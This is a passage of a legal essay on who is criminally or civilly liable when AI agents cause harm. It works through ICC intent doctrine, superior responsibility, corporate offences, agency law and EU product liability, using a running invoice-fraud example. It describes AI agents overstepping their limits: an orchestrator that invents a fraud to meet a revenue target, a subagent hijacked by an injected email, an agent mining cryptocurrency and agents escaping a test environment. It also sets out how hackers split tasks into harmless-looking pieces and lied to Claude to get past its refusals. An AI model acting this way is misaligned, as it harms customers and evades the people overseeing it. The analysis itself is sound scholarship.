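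Refusals also give power to whoever decides what a model refuses. If a few developers supply most agents, their reading of the law applies in thousands of companies at once, and a government could press them to treat lawful protest as a crime. Davidson and colleagues' audits for hidden loyalties would catch some abuses of this power. Publishing the rules would help more with ordinary disagreements, since customers and courts could see what a model is supposed to refuse.

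People who want an obedient agent can retrain an open-weight model, so law-following agents would do little to stop a skilled criminal group. They would do more to stop a manager who has only the company's approved system. This matters because the German cases on business fraud concern such managers much more than gangs. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is also more technically plausible than it may sound. Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments shows that training can make a model follow a rule even when its teammates break it. But following a rule in the instructions is easier than refusing the person who wrote them, as Köbis and colleagues' results show.

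Reliable refusal would restore only part of the safeguard that human subordinates provide, since some of the officials in Herzberg's example also warned the victims. An agent that deceived its user or called the police would be much harder to accept, because every misreading of a file could lead to a false accusation, and the user could never be sure whom the agent was working for. An agent that refuses openly and keeps a record of the order avoids both problems. The victim still gets no warning, but an investigator can read the director's own words.

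## What the person at the top must do, intend and know

A written order in the system's records would be good evidence that the sales director wanted the fraud. Without one, showing that the director controlled agents that reliably follow instructions is not enough to prove intent. The manager of a postal sorting office also runs an organisation that reliably delivers every parcel, but is not a drug dealer just because some of the parcels contain drugs.

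The ICC therefore requires an indirect perpetrator to have done more than control the right kind of organisation. The leader must have directed it towards the crime, with the intent and knowledge that Article 30 of the Rome Statute demands, and must have known the facts that gave them control. The Court does not try fraud cases, but its judges have explained these requirements in detail, so they can serve as a demanding test for the person behind an AI system.

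### Steering

According to the ICC (2014) in the Katanga judgment, the leaders who steer an organisation are those who conceive the crime, oversee its preparation at different levels and control its execution. An officer who only keeps the trucks running does none of this, even if the crime depends on them.

Typing a criminal goal into an orchestrator is plainly steering, but approving a plan is a less clear case. Suppose that in variant B the orchestrator shows the director a five-phase plan that includes the line "add service charges for customers with no recent visits", and the director clicks to approve it. The plan now runs on the director's authority, so approving it is enough to count as steering. Whether the director is guilty depends on whether they read that line and understood what it meant.

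Coco argues that a person may also be a perpetrator by omission if they have a duty to stop an AI system, realise that it is causing unlawful results and deliberately let it continue. This would apply to a director who is responsible for the system, discovers the false invoices on Wednesday and lets the remaining batches go out.

### Intent and knowledge under Article 30

Article 30 divides a crime into conduct, consequences and circumstances, and sets a mental requirement for each. In the fraud, the conduct is sending an invoice, the consequence is that a customer loses money, and the circumstance is that nobody made the repair visit. A person must mean to engage in the conduct and be aware of the circumstance. They must also either mean to cause the consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

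The Katanga judges interpreted these last words as requiring virtual certainty, which means the person must know that the consequence will follow unless something unforeseen prevents it. A man who puts a bomb on an airliner to claim the insurance on its cargo may regret the passengers' deaths, but he knows that they will die, so he intends to kill them.

The judges added that this test applies only to consequences the person did not want. Someone who wants a consequence and acts to bring it about intends it, even if the plan will probably fail. For example, a sniper who fires at a distant victim in order to kill him intends his death, even though most shots at that range miss.

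The director in variant B, who typed only a revenue target, might have had any of four attitudes to the false invoices:

| State of mind | What the director wanted or knew | Enough under Article 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hoped the system would invent visits and set the target for that reason | Yes |
| Virtual certainty | Did not want invented visits, but the same target had led to them in each of the past eight quarters | Yes |
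| Recklessness | Knew that it had happened in two of the past eight quarters and took the chance | No |
| Negligence | Never thought about it, although a careful manager would have checked | No |

### Why recklessness is not enough at the ICC

The ICC's judges did not always draw the line there. *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009) recounts that in January 2007 the pre-trial chamber in Lubanga's case held that Article 30 also covers *dolus eventualis*, the continental counterpart of recklessness. A person acts with *dolus eventualis* when they foresee that a crime may happen and accept the possibility. The same chamber avoided relying on the concept in Katanga's case in 2008.

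Other pre-trial judges rejected it in the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), which concerned the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. His troops had crossed into the Central African Republic in October 2002 and attacked civilians. The judges considered evidence that the troops had committed crimes on earlier operations, and that Bemba had continued this one after hearing reports of crimes. They concluded that he lacked the state of mind of a co-perpetrator, and sent him to trial instead as a commander who had known of his troops' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

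The judges relied mainly on the wording of Article 30, which refers to a consequence that "will" occur. The drafters could have written "may" if they had wanted to include mere possibility. The judges also cited the drafting history, because negotiators in Rome in 1998 deleted a definition of recklessness that a 1996 proposal had contained. The deletion is weaker evidence than the judges thought, because the definition was to apply only where another article expressly allowed recklessness. A note attached to the same proposal supports them better, since it made intent and knowledge the general rule and recklessness an exception.

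Badar quotes Ambos's objection that the judges' understanding of *dolus eventualis* "is by no means the only one". Some versions require awareness or certainty that the consequence will follow, and Ambos thought these could fit within Article 30. He may be right that they count as *dolus eventualis*, but a version that demands certainty would not cover someone who merely takes a chance. In 2014, the Katanga trial judges adopted the standard from the Bemba decision.

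A company can be virtually certain that its system will cause harm even when the risk in each task is tiny, if the system performs enough tasks. Suppose that one subagent in 1,000 invents a visit, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false invoice is about 4 per cent in a run of 40 subagents and more than 99 per cent over 5,000 tasks. A company that knows this rate and keeps using the system is virtually certain that some customer will receive a false invoice.

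The Duterte decision, read literally, would count this as intent, because it did not require certainty about any particular victim. But Duterte's alleged plan was to have people killed, while the company's plan is to send honest invoices. Coco notes a debate about whether a common plan must itself include crimes or needs only an "element of criminality". Requiring at least that element seems right, because otherwise every large hospital would count as intending the deaths it knows its rare mistakes will cause.

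### Laws that accept less

The Red Cross commentary on the 1977 protocol protecting civilians accepts recklessness as a sufficient mental state for the war crime of attacking them, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed it. Coco describes a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. The general could be a perpetrator under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, but at the ICC the prosecution would have to show more than a known risk of error.

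National laws on killing can also set a lower mental threshold. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large, aggressive dogs in a Californian apartment building. She had received repeated warnings, ignored advice to muzzle them and seen about 30 incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. After they killed a neighbour in the hallway, a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial because Knoller had not known that a death was highly probable. California's Supreme Court held in 2007 that the charge required only awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life.

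The dogs, like an orchestrator, did something nobody had ordered. But the warnings Knoller received were about those particular dogs, and courts and prosecutors have been slower to blame people for more general dangers. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and preferred to save money. The jury acquitted the company. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streamed programme.

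These American cases all concern deaths. For most other crimes, federal law requires that the defendant acted knowingly, although prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. English law is stricter towards the sales director, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers a person who dishonestly makes a false statement to gain money, knowing that it is or might be untrue. In Germany, *dolus eventualis* generally counts as intent. A director who knew the system had invented visits in two of the past eight quarters, and sent the next invoices without checking, would therefore be at much greater risk of conviction in London or Berlin than under the ICC's standard.

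### What the director in variant A must know about the subagents

The director who ordered the fraud wanted customers to pay for visits that never happened, which satisfies Article 30. Under the apparatus doctrine, the director must also know the facts that give them control, such as what makes the system carry out orders.

If a court applied this requirement to AI systems, the director would not need to know that there were 40 subagents, or what a subagent is. Coco reports a disagreement about how much a user of AI must understand. Some argue that users should have advanced knowledge of how the system works, while others think this unreasonable and would ask only what effects the user expected in the circumstances. The second view fits the doctrine better, since Roxin's leader need not know who will carry out the order. The director would need to know only that invoices go out after an instruction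 and that no other person has to agree. A director who had used the system for honest billing in earlier quarters would know both.

A director who orders a model to commit fraud may know that it usually refuses such orders. The director still intends to defraud, just as a sniper who is unlikely to hit the target still intends to kill.

Suppose instead that an auditor types the director's order to check that the model refuses it. The model obeys, and the invoices go out. The auditor neither wanted the fraud nor was virtually certain of it. Running the test on the live billing system may have been careless, but that is at most negligence or recklessness. To tell the auditor from the director, a court would need evidence beyond the instruction, such as a test plan or an email to a colleague.

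Proving what a leader wanted is often difficult, although some leaders make it easier. Gavilan (2026), in *ICC deputy prosecutor*, reports that at the opening of Duterte's trial on 30 November 2026, the prosecution said he had been "clear and unapologetic about his objective". AI systems can help investigators because a person who gives orders to an orchestrator usually has to write them down. Krook expects courts to use prompts and chat logs as evidence, and cites a 2025 American ruling as precedent for ordering people to preserve them. But a director can write euphemistically, as Shining Path leaders did in posters that told members whom to kill. A reader would recognise "Do what we did in March" as a criminal order only if they knew what happened in March.

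Coco considers intent fairly easy to prove if someone deploys an AI system in order to commit a crime. Intent is harder to prove when the crime was foreseeable but unwanted. The prosecution must then show that the person knew how the system was likely to behave and deployed it anyway, even though nobody can fully explain the behaviour of such systems. He expects this difficulty to prevent many prosecutions.

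Other people, such as an employee of the firm that supplies the orchestrator, may know about the director's fraud without wanting it. In the United States, knowledge alone does not make someone an accomplice. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution adverts to hide what they offered and coached advertisers on getting around the site's rules, and courts convicted several of them. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but treated the pharmacies like any other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A supplier that rewrote the director's prompt so that the model would stop refusing would resemble Backpage, while one that kept selling the director the same service as everyone else would resemble FedEx.

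### An orchestrator in the commander's place

In variant B, the orchestrator fits the Katanga judges' description of a person who steers an apparatus. It came up with the crime, prepared it by writing the tasks, and directed its execution by handing them out and collecting the results. If a human assistant working between the director and 40 clerks had done the same, the assistant would be guilty, but not the director, who had asked only for more revenue.

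Article 30 requires a person to have acted with intent and knowledge, and no court today accepts that a program is a person. This stands in the way of treating the orchestrator as a commander too. One could argue for doing so because an honest goal became a criminal plan at that point in the chain, and a judgment recording this would be accurate.

Calling the orchestrator a commander would also do little for the customers. If a general orders a brigade to take a village and the brigade commander decides to kill the inhabitants, only the brigade commander has steered the brigade towards the crime. The general may be liable for failing to prevent or punish the killings, but not for committing them. Likewise, making the orchestrator a commander would not help establish the director's guilt. It could even help the director in variant A, who might claim that the orchestrator had chosen the customers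 and written the invoices.

The director's position in variant B can change as they learn more. Suppose several customers complain the following week, and the director looks at the invoices and understands what the system did. If the company has saved the orchestrator's script and the director runs it again, sending the same tasks to new subagents, the director is steering the system towards a known fraud. It makes no difference that the orchestrator wrote the script.

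A director may also try not to learn what is happening. Delegation makes this easy, since they could tell the accounts department not to forward complaints, or ask for a report that shows only the total. Under American law, a jury could treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge, but a director who did not think to look would be negligent.

### Departures from the plan

Subagents can also go beyond a criminal order. Suppose the director in variant A orders the false invoices, and one subagent, without being told to, threatens a customer who refuses to pay. Krook suggests that a user is responsible if the AI commits a larger crime of the same kind and the user foresaw it as possible, but not if the crime is unrelated and unforeseen.

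Krook takes this rule from English joint-crime cases, such as a burglary in which one burglar knows that the other has a knife and may use it. The UK Supreme Court abandoned the rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016, holding that foresight is only evidence of intent. The rule also made the first burglar responsible for a crime the other had committed, but when a subagent sends the threat, there is no other criminal whose act the director could share.

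International law has a similar doctrine, which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called joint criminal enterprise. In its extended form, each participant in a criminal plan is responsible for a crime outside the plan if it was a natural and foreseeable consequence. Some scholars want to apply this to autonomous systems because prosecutors would not have to prove intent for the extra crime. Coco doubts that this can work because, as with the burglars, somebody must have committed the extra crime, and a machine cannot commit one. He adds that the ICC's judges do not use the doctrine.

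Without these rules, a court has to examine the director's state of mind for each crime separately. Under the ICC's standard, a director who ordered false invoices but not threats is guilty of the threats only if they were virtually certain to follow.

A mistake in carrying out the order is harder to classify. The director targeted customers who rarely check their invoices, but a subagent misread a file and billed a careful one. Herzberg thought Hitler did not intend the death of Wilhelm Schmidt, whom the killers mistook for someone else. The director, however, named no one and left the system to decide who belonged to the group. Someone who delegates the choice of victims this way seems responsible for mistakes in it, since some are bound to occur.

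### Interference from outside

In variant C the director meant to send honest invoices and did not know that one subagent was following instructions in an outsider's email. The Katanga judges included an exception for an unexpected intervention in their definition of virtual certainty, but the director would not have intended this fraud even without that exception. A director who had read warnings about prompt injection and still gave every subagent access to both the mailbox and the billing system took a risk. That might be recklessness, but the director still did not want customers to pay a stranger.

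The outsider's state of mind is easier to establish, because the false bank details show what the email was for. If the outsider wanted the money, it does not matter that they may have sent the email to 10,000 companies without knowing which of them used AI agents, or may have expected nearly all of them to ignore it. They would have to know that an agent might read the email and send invoices. Someone who forwarded the email without noticing the hidden text would lack this knowledge, and would be as innocent as the director.

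### Krook's twenty outcomes

Krook assesses whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and any hired workers would be liable in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds that the party is clearly liable in one, that liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and that the party is not liable in nine. He concludes that criminal law has a responsibility gap.

The count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, counted once in each scenario, and nobody expects a court to convict it. One guilty person is also enough for someone to answer for a crime. The single clear case, which corresponds to variant A, is a user who deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime. That case leaves no gap, even if the developer and the hired workers are innocent.

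Krook's scenario of a misaligned agent is close to variant B. A user asks an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to run it. Krook finds the user not liable because the user did not intend a crime. That result agrees with Article 30 if the user knew nothing, but his table does not cover a user who had seen the agent do the same thing before. His general discussion also lists attacks by third parties among the causes of misalignment, so variant C would fall under a scenario in which no user or developer is guilty, although the outsider who wrote the email is plainly guilty.

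The other scenarios mostly raise problems of evidence. If investigators cannot identify the user, they cannot prove what the user wanted, but the user is no less guilty. If several people give instructions to one agent, Krook would hold each responsible for the part they knew about and for any harm they could foresee from the others. In systems with many agents, he thinks intent will be hard to uncover, because each step takes the result further from the user's words. This applies to variant B, but the distance would not help the director in variant A, who wanted this result from the start.

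### A spying campaign run by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign carried out largely by Claude. It attributed the campaign to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had attacked about 30 organisations around the world and broken into a few of them. Krook cites the case as an example of a criminal user, and notes that the work would once have needed a team of human hackers.

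According to Anthropic's report, the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from examining a system to breaking into it. They divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing its clients' defences.

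This is steering in the ICC's sense, since people conceived the crime and approved its main stages. They wanted to get into these systems, so it would not help them that most attempts failed or that the agents made mistakes, which according to Anthropic included invented passwords.

The campaign fits Roxin's theory less well. His executors are ready to commit the crime and know what they are doing, whereas the hackers had to lie to the agents because Claude would probably have refused an honest request. If human employees of a fake security company had done the agents' work, they would have been innocent agents, like the nurse, and the hackers would have been ordinary indirect perpetrators. On Coco's view, the hackers are direct perpetrators because the agents are software.

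Anthropic's attribution is to a group, so a court would still need to know what each member did and knew. Someone who selected a target and approved a break-in is a perpetrator of that break-in. A member who only paid for the accounts may be no more than a helper, and would be liable only if they knew what the accounts were for.

### Harm that nobody ordered

Researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba found that an AI agent called ROME had started mining cryptocurrency during its training. Krook quotes their statement that the behaviour was "not requested by the task prompts" and not needed for the task. He describes it as illegally hacking a server, but according to the researchers' paper, the agent diverted computing power reserved for its training. The company was therefore paying for the mining, and it is doubtful that anyone else was a victim of a crime.

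Nobody steered the agent towards mining. The researchers gave it tasks and rewarded it for completing them, and nothing suggests that they foresaw this use of their machines. They therefore lacked intent under Article 30, and recklessness would require proof that they knew of the danger. If they had noticed the mining and then released the agent to customers unchanged, their position would have been much closer to that of Knoller, who knew her dogs were dangerous.

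The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had an outside victim. The people who ran the cybersecurity test presumably wanted the agents to hack, but only inside the test. A rule that makes users responsible for a larger crime of the same kind would not apply, because there was no original crime. The break-in would count as theirs under Article 30 only if they had known it was virtually certain.

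They could hardly have claimed not to know of the general risk, because developers and government testers had repeatedly seen agents break the rules of such exercises. In the Ford and Uber cases, a general risk did not lead to the company's conviction. A second escape from the same environment would be harder to excuse, because the first had shown how the agents got out.

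## Other legal routes to the people behind AI agents

A director who orders a fraud is guilty even without the apparatus doctrine. The doctrine does not make a director guilty who never thought of fraud, but the cheated customers may still have other legal options. Some rules apply to those who did not commit the crime themselves, such as a supplier, a senior manager or the company. Others require less than intent, and a civil claim can recover the money without a conviction.

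### Ordering and instigating

Critics of the control theory at the ICC would instead charge leaders with ordering crimes. Chatham House's *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (2026) distinguishes ordering from soliciting and inducing, which do not require authority over the other person. Soliciting a crime means asking someone to commit it, and inducing it means exerting stronger influence, such as persuasion.

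None of these charges could rest on the director's prompt in variant A, because they require somebody else to commit the crime, and subagents cannot. The prosecutor doesn't need them there, since the director is a direct perpetrator. Ordering becomes useful when the director has another person operate the software. Suppose the director tells an assistant to type the fraudulent goal, and the assistant understands it. The assistant then commits the fraud, and the director has instigated it. The prosecutor has to prove the instruction and the director's intent, but not how obedient or replaceable the 40 subagents are.

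In variant B, there is no criminal order for an assistant to pass on. In variant C, the outsider, too, gives instructions only to software.

### Superiors who fail to act

Under superior responsibility, in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders and civilian superiors who gave no criminal order are still responsible for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Chatham House lists four elements: a crime by a subordinate, effective control over that subordinate, fault, and a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures.

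Superior responsibility has a lower mental requirement than liability as a perpetrator. A military commander is at fault if they knew of the crimes or should have known in the circumstances. A civilian superior must have known, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. Ferdinand Nahimana was one of the civilians in charge of a Rwandan radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi in 1994. The Rwanda tribunal convicted him of incitement to genocide because he had failed to stop the station's staff.

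Command responsibility is still hard to apply. The ICC tried Jean-Pierre Bemba as a commander rather than a co-perpetrator and convicted him in 2016, but the Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018. The majority held that the trial judges had seriously erred in finding that he had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

A rule like this would be most useful in variant B, against a director who responds to the first complaints by refusing to see any more. Such a director may not be virtually certain that more false invoices will follow, but has consciously disregarded clear information. Superior responsibility itself is difficult to apply here because it covers international crimes, not fraud, and because the director's subordinates are software.

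### Can software be a subordinate?

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argued in 2020 that command responsibility can apply to autonomous cyber weapons. A commander can direct such a weapon, limit it to certain targets or times, withdraw it and replace it. ICC judges looked for similar powers when they assessed Bemba's control over his troops, including the power to issue orders, ensure compliance and withdraw units.

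Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, yet nobody proposes to treat other weapons as subordinates. Some of the judges' other indicators, such as the power to promote or discipline people and the leader's role in representing a movement's ideology, make sense only for humans. A superior must also be able to punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, and nobody can prosecute a weapon. Spadaro concludes that a commander does not have effective control over a machine, because effective control means being able to perform these duties.

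Spadaro writes that autonomous weapons lack common sense and cannot be trained like soldiers, who can apply a general rule to a new situation. This part of the argument is weaker for AI subagents, because a subagent can read a general rule against billing for unrecorded visits and apply it to a file it has never seen. A deployer can also respond to misconduct by rewriting the instructions, removing access or changing the model. These measures work like discipline, though they express no blame.

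Her other argument still applies despite the change in technology. She argues that a superior's responsibility derives from a subordinate's crime, so the crime must be complete, including the guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias respond by comparing the machine to a soldier with an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Some scholars think a commander who failed to prevent a killing by such a soldier can be punished even though the soldier cannot. On this view, an unlawful attack by a weapon would be enough to make the commander responsible.

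Spadaro answers that an excuse is exceptional, whereas no machine can ever form the required state of mind. Rarity alone is a poor reason for treating the two cases differently. A better reason is that a soldier with an excuse may still have intended to kill, so only the blame is missing, while on the usual legal view a machine contributes only the outward event.

The same requirement can protect the humans who operate the machine and everyone above them. Chatham House describes an operator who has little time to approve a list of military networks that an AI system has identified and cannot check how the system chose them. If the system then attacks a civilian network, the operator has probably committed no crime, because they neither intended nor foresaw the result. The operator's superior is then not responsible either.

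Spadaro does find a use for the doctrine after the first accident. The operator may be innocent when an autonomous weapon first hits civilians unexpectedly, but from then on both operator and superior know that the weapon can do this. If the operator later commits a crime by using the faulty weapon again, a superior who knew or should have known and did nothing may be held responsible for it. To avoid liability, the superior might have to withdraw the weapon until it is reprogrammed.

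She also describes what a careful superior does before anything goes wrong. The superior makes sure operators know how the system can malfunction and how to switch it off, limits where and when they may use it, and has them report on each attack. A company that runs AI agents could adopt the same rules.

Some scholars would amend the doctrine so that a machine's conduct is enough to make a commander liable. Spadaro opposes this because it would amount to punishing negligence in anyone who appears to be in control. She quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it unjust to hold commanders criminally liable for actions of a weapon that they "can neither predict nor punish". Crootof's objection is strong when the penalty is a prison sentence for mass murder, but much weaker when it is a fine or an order to pay compensation.

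### Helping someone else's crime

Unlike ordering and superior responsibility, aiding does not require a guilty subagent. If the director in variant A is a perpetrator, anyone who knowingly helps the director can be an accessory. This makes aiding the most natural criminal charge against someone at the developer or deployer.

Legal systems differ on the state of mind a helper must have to be guilty. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. In the UK, according to Chatham House, a helper must intend to assist but can be guilty even if indifferent to whether the crime happens. If an engineer at the firm that supplies the orchestrator learns what the director is planning and connects the billing system anyway because the contract requires it, the engineer probably lacks the purpose that the Rome Statute requires, but could be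 guilty in England.

Chatham House considers the same problem for the heads of social media companies whose algorithms spread calls for violence. Providing the platform and amplifying the posts could count as assistance, but in many cases these executives will lack the necessary intent. But if an authoritarian leader has a domestic provider built to serve the regime's criminal policies, the provider's chief executive could be an accessory, as could an AI developer that trained a model for the same regime.

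Aiding does not apply in variant B, where no human has committed a crime that anyone could help with. In variant C it could apply to a person who wrote the hidden instruction for the outsider or provided the bank account, but not to the director, who did not know there was a crime to assist.

Article 25(3)(d), the provision under which the ICC convicted Katanga, covers contributions to a crime by a group of persons with a common purpose. The contributor need only know that the group intends to commit the crime, so a supplier who does not share the group's purpose can be guilty. ICC judges disagree about how large the contribution must be. The provision would fit a programmer who maintains AI agents for a militia's hackers and knows what the hackers are planning. A director with 40 subagents would fall outside it, because one person and some software are not a group of persons.

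### The ICC Prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) explains how the office intends to use these provisions when computers are involved. The draft appeared in March 2025, and the final version followed on 3 December 2025. According to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*, the final policy treats the Statute as technology-neutral and does not expand the Court's jurisdiction. Ordinary hacking and fraud remain outside that jurisdiction unless they form part of or facilitate an international crime. No publicly known ICC case has yet focused on cyber-enabled crime.

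The draft uses "facilitation" loosely for every form of responsibility other than individual or joint perpetration. For instance, a superior can send an order electronically, and surveillance specialists can help a military unit find the civilians it is killing. Someone can also facilitate a cyberattack by providing money for the malware that others use in it. The Office said it was ready to prosecute such accomplices whatever means the perpetrators used.

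In one paragraph of the draft, the Office described a spectrum of AI, from a mere tool to a possible future system with sentience or even personhood. In between are autonomous tools whose effects neither their designers nor their users intended or foresaw. The Office said the usual principles apply to such cases, including the requirement of a guilty mind and the rules on mistakes.

The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the Court, wrote that the draft did not deal sufficiently with semi-autonomous or opaque AI systems, and asked the Office to explain how Articles 25 and 28 would apply to them. The NUS Centre for International Law, in Singapore, reports a similar complaint by a contributor named Carpenter, who thought the draft's catch-all approach missed cases in which AI leaves no human responsible.

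The Office could hardly have given them everything they wanted, because a prosecutor's policy cannot lower the mental requirement in a treaty. But it could have worked through an example, such as a commander who keeps using a targeting system after it has struck a hospital. The final policy does not settle how autonomous AI systems affect responsibility, though according to the American Society of International Law it recognises the need to understand this.

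The draft also suggested that responsibility for contributing to a group's crime might be "especially effective" against people who facilitate cyber-enabled crimes. Rethinking SLIC's *The Easy Way Out* objects that the Office gave no method or detailed example to support this. Only two people, Katanga and Al Hassan, have been convicted on that basis at the ICC. The article suggests that "effective" means easy to prove, and argues that a prosecutor should first establish what a person did and then choose the charge that describes it. The objection is fair as a point about accurate labelling, but a charge that requires only knowledge may be the accurate one for a supplier who knew what the group intended without sharing that intent.

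The ICC can try only natural persons, so it cannot convict an AI company. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025) reproduces a passage of the final policy under which the Office may contact a company or its staff directly to notify them of their alleged involvement in crimes, prompt an internal inquiry, or warn them of the legal risks. Such a warning could have legal consequences for its recipients, because an executive who keeps serving a customer after being warned can no longer claim not to have known what the customer was doing.

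### Companies that fail to prevent crime

National law can punish companies, and some offences concern how a company is organised. The best fit for variant A is the British offence of failure to prevent fraud, which has applied since September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The prosecution does not have to show that senior managers knew about the fraud.

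The sales director is an employee who committed fraud for the company's benefit, so the company would have to defend its procedures. Its defence would be weak if it had let one manager start a system that bills thousands of people without checking the bills against records of visits. The offence therefore adds the company as a defendant, and the company had the power to install that check.

The offence probably does not apply in variant B, because it requires a person to have committed fraud. The subagents performed services for the company, but they are not people, and the director lacked intent. The law was written for dishonest staff and has no provision for cases where nobody involved was dishonest.

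Swiss law comes closer. Under Article 102 of the Criminal Code, a company can be fined up to five million francs if someone commits an offence in the course of its business and poor organisation makes it impossible to tell who. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court still requires proof that somebody in the company committed the offence. In 2016 it upheld the acquittal of the bank PostFinance on a money laundering charge because that proof was missing. Article 102 therefore helps when nobody can trace an instruction through a delegation chain to the guilty employee, but not in variant B, where no employee is guilty.

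Under German law, managers can be fined for intentionally or negligently failing to supervise a business if proper supervision would have prevented an offence or made it much harder to commit. This offence describes the failure in variant B more accurately than fraud does. It is uncertain whether it would apply, again because fraud requires intent and nobody intended it.

Legislators could remove the obstacle by making it an offence to run an automated system without reasonable safeguards if the system does something that would be a crime for a human. A company could defend itself by showing its tests, limits and checks. The offence would punish the company for its own fault, which avoids Crootof's objection. The penalty could be a fine.

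### Agency law and an employer's liability

In private law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. An employer has to compensate victims of wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. In variant A, the customers could therefore sue the company as well as the director.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economic theory behind it to examine software agents. The familiar problems are that an agent has information its principal lacks, has discretion over how to do the work, and may not be loyal. All three arise in Variant B, where the company did not know how the orchestrator had raised revenue, and the orchestrator chose the method itself and put the target above the company's interest in staying honest.

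Kolt mainly argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents work badly on software. Principals influence human agents with pay, monitor them and sue them if they cheat. An AI agent does not work for a salary, may make decisions that nobody can explain, and acts faster and on a larger scale than a supervisor can follow. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to settle who is liable for them.

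Agency law also assumes that an agent is a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This disadvantages the principal as well as the victim. When a human agent appoints a subagent, the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's work. An AI orchestrator that appoints 40 subagents has no such legal responsibility, so the company using it bears the losses unless a contract passes them to the developer.

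For the customers in variant B, treating the software as an instrument may be enough. The company invoiced them for work that nobody did and took their money. They can ask for it back without proving that anyone was dishonest. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024 after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

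Variant C is harder because the money went to the outsider. The customers could rely on an English case, *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), in which a clerk at a firm of solicitors tricked a client into signing her property over to him and kept the proceeds. The House of Lords held the firm liable, even though it gained nothing, because it had put the clerk in a position to deal with clients. The company likewise gave its subagent the mailbox and the power to invoice, and customers had good reason to trust what came from it. But unlike the clerk, the subagent is not an employee and did not act for its own benefit, so a court would have to extend the case. The customers could also argue that the company was negligent in letting an agent that reads outside email send invoices.

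### Liability without fault

Strict liability makes a person legally responsible for harm without proof of intent or carelessness. Krook concludes that AI agents leave a responsibility gap in criminal law, and considers strict liability for developers and for users. It would cover variant B, where every charge that requires a guilty mind fails.

One objection to criminal strict liability is that a conviction blames a person who may have done everything right. Many countries accept strict liability for minor regulatory offences, usually with fines, but fraud is a different kind of accusation. Chatham House thinks the gravity of calling something an international crime weighs against dropping the fault requirement for such crimes.

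Civil strict liability is easier to justify because it distributes a loss without condemning anyone. It is harder to decide who should pay. The user chooses the goal, benefits from the result and can check the output. The developer can spread the cost over all its customers and is the only one who can change how the model behaves. If only the user pays, developers have less reason to stop their models from inventing frauds, but if only the developer pays, the sales director has less reason to check the invoices, and a developer of open-weight models may be liable for versions that others have retrained.

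In variant A the director ordered what the system did, which is a reason to treat users more strictly than developers. In variant B the developer's model turned an honest goal into a fraud, so the case for making the developer share the cost is stronger. If victims could sue either the user or the developer, and those two then divided the loss, victims would not have to work out what went wrong inside the system.

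### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. The manufacturer is liable if a defect causes harm, and the victim need not prove carelessness. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

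The victim must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link, provided the victim shows that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, which could matter when somebody exploits a security weakness.

None of this helps the customers in the running example. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, whereas the customers are businesses with purely financial losses. If a subagent had cancelled a genuine boiler inspection and the boiler had burned someone, the injured person could have a claim against the manufacturer of the defective system.

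A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, so customers who lose only money depend on national law.

### California's AB 316 and a draft in Congress

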